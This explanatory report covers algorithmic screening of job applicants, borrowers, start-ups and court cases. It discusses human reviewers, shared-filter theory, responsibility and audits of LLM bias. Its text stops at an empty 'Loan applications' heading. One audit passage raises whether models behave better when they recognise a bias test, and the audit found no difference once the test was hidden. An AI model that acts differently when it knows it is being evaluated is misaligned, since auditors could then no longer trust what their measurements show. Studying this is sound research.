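# Algorithmic filtering in hiring, investment and court decisions, and how to tell whether a human decided

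## How software filters applicants, borrowers, companies and court cases, and where a human comes in

Algorithmic filtering, or screening, is the use of software to decide which people, companies or cases go forward and which drop out or rank low on a list. Employers use it on job applications, banks on loan requests, investment funds on young companies, and some courts on accused people and case files. Officially, the software usually only produces a recommendation, which can be a score, a rank or a proposed outcome, and a person makes the decision. That person, the human reviewer, sees the recommendation and can accept or change it. A decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override.

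Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to earlier work cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). In lending, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, covers 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The ECB put those ten at about 67% of the large banks that reported doing so, which implies about 15 banks out of 110, or one in seven. This figure counts only AI models, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unsettled whether EU law treats logistic regression, a standard statistical method behind older credit scores, as AI. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) finds that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, but that figure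 is less useful here because it covers everything from meeting minutes to fraud alerts.

### Formulas, learned rankings and language models

The oldest screening software applies rules that people wrote. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) recounts that early applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications, searched résumés for exact words and scored them by how often those words occurred. A traditional credit scorecard works similarly. It adds points for a long repayment history and subtracts points for a missed payment, so anyone who has the formula can recalculate the score.

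With machine learning, a program works out the weights from past examples. The vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. Nobody specified how a good employee plays, so the employer influenced the result mainly by choosing which employees served as examples.

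A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read, score and write documents. An employer can give it a résumé, a job description and written instructions, and get back a score, a ranking or a paragraph of reasons. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to rank candidates with an LLM. Scoring each candidate alone takes little computation, but the scores are hard to compare between candidates. Comparing candidates two at a time better captures which one is preferred. Ranking the whole list at once comes closest to the shortlist a recruiter receives, though the order of the résumés in the input can affect the ranking. Someone needs to check the LLM's reasons separately against the résumé, because a plausible explanation may not match it.

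### A job application

Employers choose the knockout questions on a job application form, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country, holds a required certificate or can work a given shift. Software can then automatically reject an applicant who gives a wrong answer, without anyone reading it.

The software then parses the résumé, pulling out employers, dates and skills and putting them into fields. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the system usually then turns the résumé and the job description into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and measures how closely the vectors' directions match. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. If each vector had two numbers instead of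 hundreds, a résumé at (3, 4) and a job description at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. Some systems have an LLM give the score instead.

The recruiter then sees a ranked shortlist, sometimes with colours in place of numbers. Some pymetrics clients, for example, saw red, yellow and green instead of the underlying score, which ran from 0 to 1 with a standard cut-off of 0.5. People conduct the interviews and make the final choice.

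Recruiters often say that their tracking system rejects no one, which is technically true according to *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025), an article from Oregon State University's careers office. Most early-career applicants fail because they rank low and the recruiter never reaches them. Ranking is optional, however. If an employer has not switched it on, the recruiter sees applications in order of arrival, according to careers advice from the College of Wooster. The same product can therefore filter applicants at one company and only store their applications at another.

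A person can also act before the software does. At Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, an analyst reads each employer's vacancy, turns it into filters and keywords, searches the candidate database, reviews the results and sends the employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the agency, found no documentation or audit trail of the keywords. Even though a person handled every vacancy, nobody could reconstruct afterwards why a particular jobseeker did not appear in the search results.

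### A loan request

A lender usually asks a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have repaid earlier debts, for a report and a score on the loan applicant. The FICO score, common in the United States, runs from 300 to 850. The lender's software adds the applicant's income and the size of the loan, checks fixed rules (no recent bankruptcy, say) and estimates the chance of default. The lender then decides mostly by cut-offs. It might approve everyone above 700, refuse everyone below 620 and send those in between to manual review. The underwriter, the employee who assesses this middle group, sees the file, the score and often the factors that lowered it, but does not see the clear refusals.

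Even supervisors have trouble establishing how much of this runs without people. The 13 banks in the ECB workshops said that AI models support human decisions in credit scoring, except for small retail loans. One page of the ECB's summary describes those loans as "sometimes" automated, and another as "often" automated. The banks disagreed about what a "human in the loop" is. At some, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked. A person can explain a refusal without having reviewed it, so the phrase "human in the loop" is by itself weak evidence that anyone reviewed the decision.

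Few US banks approve small-business loans automatically. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, found that in 2022 one bank in ten had a scoring system that could partly or fully automate some small-business underwriting, excluding credit cards. Fewer than one in thirty banks approved loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred would do so for a loan of $250,000. The questionnaire, hosted by the U.S. Census Bureau (2022), defined automated underwriting as happening "without manual or human intervention" but also asked about partial automation, so the one in ten includes banks where a person completes the underwriting.

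Financial firms have adopted LLMs faster for other work than for loan decisions. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 European banks used generative AI for credit scoring in 2025. The banks relied mainly on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026 in which 86% of 196 responding firms used AI for some purpose, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of the firms expected to let AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

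### A start-up in search of investment

Funds that invest in start-ups can meet only a small fraction of the companies that might interest them, so some use software to search company registers, funding databases, job advertisements, web traffic and app downloads for candidates. A model scores each company by how closely it resembles firms that later grew or raised money, and an analyst receives a list with a profile of each. When a company approaches the fund, an LLM can summarize its pitch deck (the slides in which founders present their business) and score it against the fund's stated interests.

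People make most of the decisions from there on. An analyst picks companies to call, a partner meets the founders, the team checks accounts and customers, and an investment committee votes. The committee sees a memo, perhaps partly written by an LLM, about a handful of companies, but does not see the thousands further down the list.

Unlike a rejected job applicant, a founder whose company an investment fund's software ranked 4,000th may never have applied for anything, so there may be no refusal to date, count or contest. An outsider would need the fund's own list to learn that the company had been ranked.

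### A court case

In many US jurisdictions, software scores an accused person soon after arrest. This pretrial risk score predicts whether the person, if released before trial, will miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used example, uses published weights to add up points for nine facts, among them age, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. A local table then turns the scores into a suggested level of supervision. The judge sees the scores and the suggestion, hears the lawyers, and can order something else.

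Later in a case, whether criminal or civil, judges can use software to search for precedents. The software takes the facts or the legal question and lists earlier cases in order of similarity. Chinese courts have built such searches into the systems judges use to handle their files. If a judge reads only the first five results, the ranking determines which of these cases the judge considers, even though the software gives no verdict.

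At the last step, the ruling, an LLM can draft the facts, reasons and order from the pleadings and a short instruction. The judge may edit the draft before signing it. Judges in several countries now report using LLMs in their work. The parties ordinarily receive only the signed text, so they can't tell from it whether the judge decided the outcome before asking for a draft or took the outcome from the draft.

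### Four questions inside "who decided?"

"Who decided?" is ambiguous because it combines four questions: who ranked the candidates or cases, who chose the outcome, who wrote the reasons, and who is answerable for the result. The answer to all four is the same person in a village court with one judge and no clerk, but the answers typically differ when screening software is used.

| Process | Who ranked | Who chose the outcome | Who wrote the reasons | Who is answerable |
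|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | A vendor's model, within the employer's filters | The cut-off for those below it; the recruiter for those above | Often nobody, beyond a standard email | The employer; the vendor's share is in dispute |
| Loan request | Bureau score and lender's model | The cut-offs for clear cases; an underwriter for the middle band | Software, from the factors that lowered the score | The lender |
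| Start-up | The fund's model, then an analyst | Partners, for the companies they meet | Analysts or an LLM, in an internal memo | The partners, towards the fund's investors |
| Court case | Risk formula or search engine | The judge, at least formally | Judge, clerk or LLM | The judge, subject to appeal |

Evidence of who wrote a decision does not establish who made it. A judge may decide a case alone and then have an LLM write the ruling. A loan officer can write a letter entirely in her own words about a refusal she had no power to change.

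Law and contract determine who is answerable for a decision, and that person may never have seen the file. Responsibility also tends to be split among several companies. An employer may buy a tracking system from one firm, which gets its résumé parser from a second and its language model from a third. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that such dependencies spread responsibility in ways that let discrimination persist. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued the software vendor rather than the employers.

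### One thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five identical jobs. Software passes 50 of them to a recruiter, who interviews those 50 and hires 5. The employer can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision, but the recruiter made only 45 of the 995 rejections. The software made the other 950, just over 95%. Somebody chose how many applicants the software would pass, but did so without looking at any of them. Data protection law calls a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement a "solely automated decision".

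The recruiter's independent judgment doesn't help the 950 applicants she never sees. If each of her 45 refusals counts as an override, she departed from the software 90% of the time, which looks like vigorous oversight even though she reviewed only 50 of the 1,000 applicants. The result is the same if the software ranks all 1,000 without rejecting anyone and she stops reading after the fiftieth.

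The positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, and the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, or roughly 1,000 per position. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because they assume a hiring manager was unlikely to consider them further. That assumption is reasonable at such volumes but less so for small pools, where earlier work they cite found that applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

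The recruiter may not pay close attention to the 50 applicants she does see. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, she might read a résumé that plainly lacks the required licence, see a score of 0.93, and invite the applicant anyway. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without making one's own assessment, as when she invites the top ten applicants without reading their résumés. Her decisions may still all be right if the software's recommendations are. A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, because a recruiter who agrees with every recommendation may have examined each one closely.

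The filter can also fall more heavily on some people than on others. Disparate impact, or adverse impact, is a rule or tool's disproportionate harm to a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. US regulators use a rough test, the four-fifths rule: divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and look harder if the result is below 0.8. Say the 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, and the software passes 30 men and 20 women. The rates are 6% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.67. But the gap must also be too large for chance. The usual check divides the difference in rates by its standard error,

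z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants and p the selection rate overall, and asks for at least 1.96. Here z is only 1.45. Had the software passed 32 men and 18 women, z would be 2.03 and the employer would have some explaining to do, even if the recruiter then treated all 50 with perfect fairness.

Many of the 950 will apply elsewhere, and may be screened by the same software there. Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations make decisions with the same or very similar software. Systemic rejection means that every organisation a person applies to rejects them. At pymetrics, 42 models each screened applicants for more than one company. An applicant who fell below such a model's cut-off at the first company also fell below it at the second, and the second recruiter had no better chance than the first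 of noticing a mistake.

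## What theory predicts about shared filters and human reviewers

### Why a better shared tool can make hiring worse

Employers who use the same screening software share its mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a common algorithm, which is more accurate. The human evaluators make mistakes independently of each other, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

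Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, a list becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If each wrong pair divides a list's likelihood by 2 for the human evaluators and by 2.2 for the algorithm, a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

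The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm, since its hire is worth 1.48 on average, compared with 1.43 with a human evaluator. But if both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the same list, and that person is worth only 1.00 on average. If each firm used its own human evaluator, the second firm would have a separate list, often with a different name at the top, and its hire would be worth 1.05 on average. The second firm loses slightly more from the algorithm than the first gains, so the two hires together are worth 2.478 with it and 2.483 without it.

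Each firm does better with the algorithm than with its human evaluator, whatever its rival uses. Averaged over hiring first and hiring second, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gets 1.239 with the algorithm and 1.227 with its human evaluator. If the rival uses a human evaluator, the firm gets 1.282 with the algorithm and 1.241 with its human evaluator. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and each gets slightly less than if both had used human evaluators (1.239 instead of 1.241).

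Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in a ranking must be worth more on average than the next. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking by repeated draws weighted towards better candidates, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

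The losses in the model's examples are small: about 4% in one with three candidates, and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in one with three firms. If the algorithm is much better than the human evaluators, both firms gain. The model proves that a shared tool can do harm in ordinary conditions, but it does not show that the harm is common or large.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when each firm freely chooses its source of rankings, the best possible total value of hires is at most twice what the firms achieve. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) The proof divides the hires in the best possible outcome into those whom an earlier firm would have taken in the actual outcome and those still available. One of these groups makes up at least half the total value. If it is the first, the firms have hired those people.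 If it is the second, each firm could have switched to its ideal source and done at least as well as with the available candidate. Since no firm gains by switching, the actual total must be at least as high as that group's value. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A source with a systematic bias against some candidates can break the second assumption, and the guarantee then weakens or disappears.

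### Ten employers, one applicant

Applicants worry instead that every employer will reject the same people. If ten employers each reject 80% of applicants and judge independently, all ten reject a given applicant with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If their judgments are identical, the probability is 80%. If five of the ten share one vendor's model and the other five judge independently, the applicant faces six separate judgments, and the probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

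Even without shared software, the real figure would probably be above 11%, because an applicant who lacks the skills for one job often lacks them for the next. In the one large set of real data, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions received no recommendation from the software for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. For the same reason, part of that excess may reflect the applicants rather than the common vendor.

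Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make the moral case against shared filters in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that a single employer who rejects people for a pointless reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces, doesn't wrong them, because an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Racial discrimination and broken promises wrong people for other reasons.) But if the same pointless reason operates across a whole industry, it shuts applicants out of an important part of life, and that needs a justification. There is none if the filter is arbitrary and some if it is accurate, though perhaps not enough when the exclusion is very broad.

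They propose choosing between models at random, since several models can be about equally accurate overall and still make mistakes about different people. Suppose one model rejects a certain qualified applicant and another accepts her. If ten employers all use the first, she has no chance. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Buying from different vendors may help less, since models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, as tests of LLMs have found.

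One objection to the ten-employer example is that it counts rejections rather than jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to all ten employers, and each employer has 20 vacancies. Independent filters would together pass about 893 different people, while a shared filter would pass the same 200 for every employer. In both cases, 200 of the 1,000 applicants would get jobs.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model shared algorithms in a market with many employers, where applicants also have preferences. They study stable outcomes, in which no employer and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches. In these outcomes, sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. With a shared algorithm, anyone who scores high enough for one employer scores high enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice.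 Sharing also reduces the advantage of applicants who can send out many applications.

Strong applicants lose out under a shared algorithm when it happens to underrate them. When employers evaluate applicants independently, an applicant needs only one score above the hiring threshold. As the number of employers grows, an applicant's highest score becomes a reliable guide to quality, and almost only the best applicants get jobs. This holds if very large scoring errors are rare, but if they are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck.

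Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to examples with fixed cut-offs, like the ten employers above, because such examples assume that more jobs exist when employers judge differently from one another. In their simulations, a single algorithm that averaged all the employers' estimates chose better candidates than the employers did on their own. Employers would have to pool their information to do this, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt is practical.

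Their point about jobs is right when the number of vacancies is fixed. They extend it to loans, where it is weaker because a bank that finds fewer acceptable borrowers can put its money elsewhere. It also leaves out whether a person ever considers the applicant. Someone at one or more of the ten companies could look at 893 of the 1,000 applicants if the filters are independent, but at only 200 if the companies share a filter, because software alone rejects the other 800. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a look from a recruiter is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. That may be true for the applicant, but whether a recruiter looks makes a large difference to how many of the rejections a person can claim to have made.

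### When a human reviewer helps

Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A human reviewer corrects 30% of these errors but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs. She fixes 30 cases and spoils 45, so 115 cases end up wrong instead of 100. She has some skill, since she is six times as likely to override an error as a correct output. But there are nine times as many correct outputs as errors, so 60% of her overrides are mistakes.

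In general, let e be the share of cases the tool gets wrong, c the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct outputs she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > s × (1 − e), or equivalently c/s > (1 − e)/e.

The table applies this to the same reviewer with four different tools.

| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors after review |
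|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 76 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 300 | 90 | 35 | 245 |

On balance, the reviewer neither helps nor harms when the tool is wrong in one case in seven. If a company replaces a poor tool with a good one, the same reviewers can therefore go from helping to doing harm, even though they work exactly as well as before.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If correcting an error does w times as much good as spoiling a correct output does harm, the condition becomes w × c × e > s × (1 − e). In the first example, w has to be more than 1.5. A loan officer could meet this condition if the errors she corrects are mostly approvals of bad loans and the correct outputs she spoils are mostly approvals of good ones, because a bank usually loses far more on a default than it earns in interest on a sound loan.

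Errors the reviewer never sees, such as wrongful rejections far down a ranked list, count as uncorrected. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can notice an error and still replace it with another wrong answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected a model's wrong suggestion got the answer right only 29% of the time.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that explains where c and s come from when a person forms her own view and then sees the AI's. She corrects an error if her own view was right and she keeps it. She spoils a correct output if her own view was wrong and she keeps it. If she is right with probability h, independently of the AI, then

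c = h × (chance she keeps a right view against wrong advice),

s = (1 − h) × (chance she keeps a wrong view against right advice).

Stubbornness raises both numbers, so telling reviewers to trust the software less or to trust it more doesn't help by itself. They need to be able to tell good advice from bad.

Across ten datasets, from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 77% of the time. When only the person was right (13% of cases), they kept their view 80% of the time. When only the AI was right (21% of cases), they changed their mind just 34% of the time. At these average rates, people reviewing 1,000 cases would correct 104 of the AI's errors but overrule 139 of its correct answers. That would leave 735 right answers, compared with 770 for the AI alone. People did improve on the AI in some tasks. In others the loss was larger than average, as in *Humans incorrectly reject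 confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), where people who saw the output of a 90% accurate lie-detection model were right only 76% of the time.

Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, this method is right 92.8% of the time, better than either alone. If people are right only 70% of the time, it is right 86.8% of the time, worse than the tool alone. In practice the errors aren't independent, because people and AI often find the same cases hard. The method still beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It can also leave a record of what the first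 person thought before the software could influence her, which makes it much easier to establish later that a human judged the case.

### Who answers for the result

A reviewer who adds errors might still be worth having if she ensured that somebody was responsible. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively.

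Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added that people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their programs but disclaim liability for them. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

Hiring software fits this description well, because the vendor trains the model, the employer picks the example employees, a manager sets the cut-off, and the recruiter stops reading at the fiftieth name. Each of them can truthfully say that someone else shaped the result. Involving many people makes responsibility harder to trace but doesn't remove it, and good records help. At Barcelona Activa, the obstacle was that the record of keywords was missing, not the number of people involved.

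Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. People ordinarily deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. The manufacturer can't foresee everything the machine will do, and the operator can't fully control it, so it would be unfair to blame either.

Critics reply that people still control whether to use the machine. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible can also mean demanding reasons or a change in behaviour, even if that person didn't foresee the harm. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think the gaps are real but of several kinds. Cases in which nobody is to blame need different remedies from cases in which nobody can explain the decision to the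 public.

Applied to screening software, Matthias's argument is more convincing for single cases than for patterns. An employer may have been unable to foresee that the model would reject a particular welder. But it can test how often the model rejects qualified welders, and if it never runs that test, it is to blame for not knowing.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that the behaviour can be followed back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A recruiter who receives only a ranking fails the second condition. So does a manager who sets the cut-off without knowing what the score measures, even though he has more influence than anyone else over who gets through.

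If the responsible person is hard to find, the nearest one may get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but the human operator of an automated system protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. Elish's cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

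Whether a reviewer is in this position depends on how much control she had. A benefits officer who has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so blaming her for a missed error would illustrate Elish's point. Blaming a judge who signs an LLM's draft unread would not, because she had the file, the authority and usually the time to review it. Blame also doesn't always fall on the nearest person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the applicant sued the vendor.

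Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the law can create crumple zones. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. The policies also legitimise faulty tools. An agency can justify a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the employee who oversees it, then leave that employee with the blame. Green would instead require agencies to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

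Critics can question the first step, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence on human oversight as mixed. We would expect mixed evidence if the same reviewer helps with one tool and does harm with another. But Green's conclusion doesn't require that reviewers always fail, only that the rules let an agency rely on a reviewer without checking whether she improves anything. A more serious problem is that public approval could also turn into rubber-stamping.

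The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that she can consider facts that aren't in the data. A borrower may have missed three payments because he was in hospital, and Green himself accepts that officials need discretion for circumstances that no rule anticipated. A reviewer who concentrates on such cases can correct many errors and introduce few. The borrower can also explain himself to her, provided that she has the power to change the outcome.

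Reviewers can also undo some of the harm of a shared filter. Suppose all ten employers use the software that rejects 80% of applicants, but a reviewer at each one independently lets through 5% of the rejected applicants. The probability that all ten reject a given applicant then falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 48%. This works even if the reviewers aren't good judges, as long as they read applications from the reject pile.

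## Controlled tests of the models that do the screening

How much a human reviewer has to correct depends on which mistakes the software makes. Researchers mostly test for unequal treatment with correspondence experiments, in which they submit applications that are identical except for one trait and see whether that trait changes the outcome. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 with a study in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with typically White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

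This experiment is easier to run on an LLM than on an employer. An employer may notice two identical résumés, but a model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can submit thousands of pairs. The gap comes only from pairs in which the two applicants get different answers. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

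### Names, gender and age in hiring

That test comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which asked 14 models whether to advance applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the US. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names slightly more than large US employers had in an earlier field experiment (1.6 points). None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women. The gap was largest for Claude 3 Haiku, at 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

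Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then came closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) stated applicants' traits outright instead of implying them through names. Each of 18 models rated 32 versions of an applicant for an operations manager job from 0 to 100, ten times per version. Women scored 0.37 points higher than men, Black applicants 1.14 points higher than White applicants, and old applicants 0.38 points lower than young ones. White men without degrees averaged 92.7, 3.66 points below Black women with degrees. More than half of that difference comes from the degree, which an employer may have good reason to consider.

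Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. They tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, loan applications and emergency-room cases under names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated the files one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked files in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first moved an applicant up 0.11 places in the ranking, about as much as any name did.

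Models might behave better when they recognise a test. When asked openly what a request was for, the five models identified the undisguised comparisons as tests of bias or fairness 89% of the time, and they ranked the four identical applications equally every time. But they also ranked applications equally when these differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may mean that the applications were equally good. Vohra and Ravikiran then hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models called it a bias test only 2% of the time, and names still made no detectable difference.

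Results can also depend on whether a model compares applicants or scores them separately. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which LLMs picked women's résumés more often than men's when comparing two at a time, but scored men and women about equally when reading each résumé alone. An employer whose software compares applicants therefore can't rely on an audit of individual scores.

### Résumés written by the model that reads them

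Many applicants now write their résumés with LLMs, which can give them an advantage unrelated to race or gender. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common. They removed the opening summary from each, had an LLM write a new one from the rest of the résumé, and asked the same LLM which of the two was stronger.

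An LLM might choose its own summary because that summary is better written, so Xu and colleagues tried to hold quality constant. Both summaries in each pair described the same person, and the researchers told the LLM to keep to a typical length. They used a regression to compare the summaries within each pair, controlling for features such as word count, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. For three of the models, 18 people also judged pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them.

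With the regression controls, the five largest models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%, which is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human-written one. At 82%, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. The three models with human ratings often chose their own summary even when people thought the human-written one was better.

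Some of this may be a preference for LLM writing in general. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. Of the three models that Xu and colleagues compared with one another, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries after the controls, by 12% to 16%. The models also read only the summaries, while a real screening tool would read the whole résumé.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, five people entered the pool twice, once with a summary they had written and once with one the LLM had written, and the same LLM picked four of the ten résumés. Applicants who used the employer's LLM were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those who wrote their own summaries, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

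Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced self-preference from 79% to 30% in LLaMA 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote brought GPT-4o down to 30%. The vote may be less effective than this suggests, because adding two random votes instead would have brought it down to 41%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the exact percentages don't describe current models.

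### Different models, similar mistakes

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model may be accepted by another's if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 LLMs from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and counted any difference between a model's rating and the human rating as an error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. More accurate models had more similar errors.

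Mistakes in the human ratings may explain some of this. If the researchers underrated an applicant, all the models that rated the applicant correctly would seem to make the same error. Multiple-choice questions with known answers avoid this problem, and they showed a similar pattern. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

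Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview from any of them. When each employer used one of the 20 LLMs, picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the employers used the same LLM, the figure would be 75%. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without an interview than sharing one model does, but far more than independent judgments would. Some of those rejections may be deserved, since some people are a poor fit for the job.

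In another simulation, 60 people applied for jobs at 30 employers, each with one vacancy. As the theory of shared filters predicts, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all employers used the same LLM. Employers hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company, even though these models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen models did, so accuracy helped employers more than variety in this market. The latest models at the time were from 2024 and included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. If errors have continued to become more similar as accuracy has improved, switching vendors would protect applicants less today.

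### Loan applications

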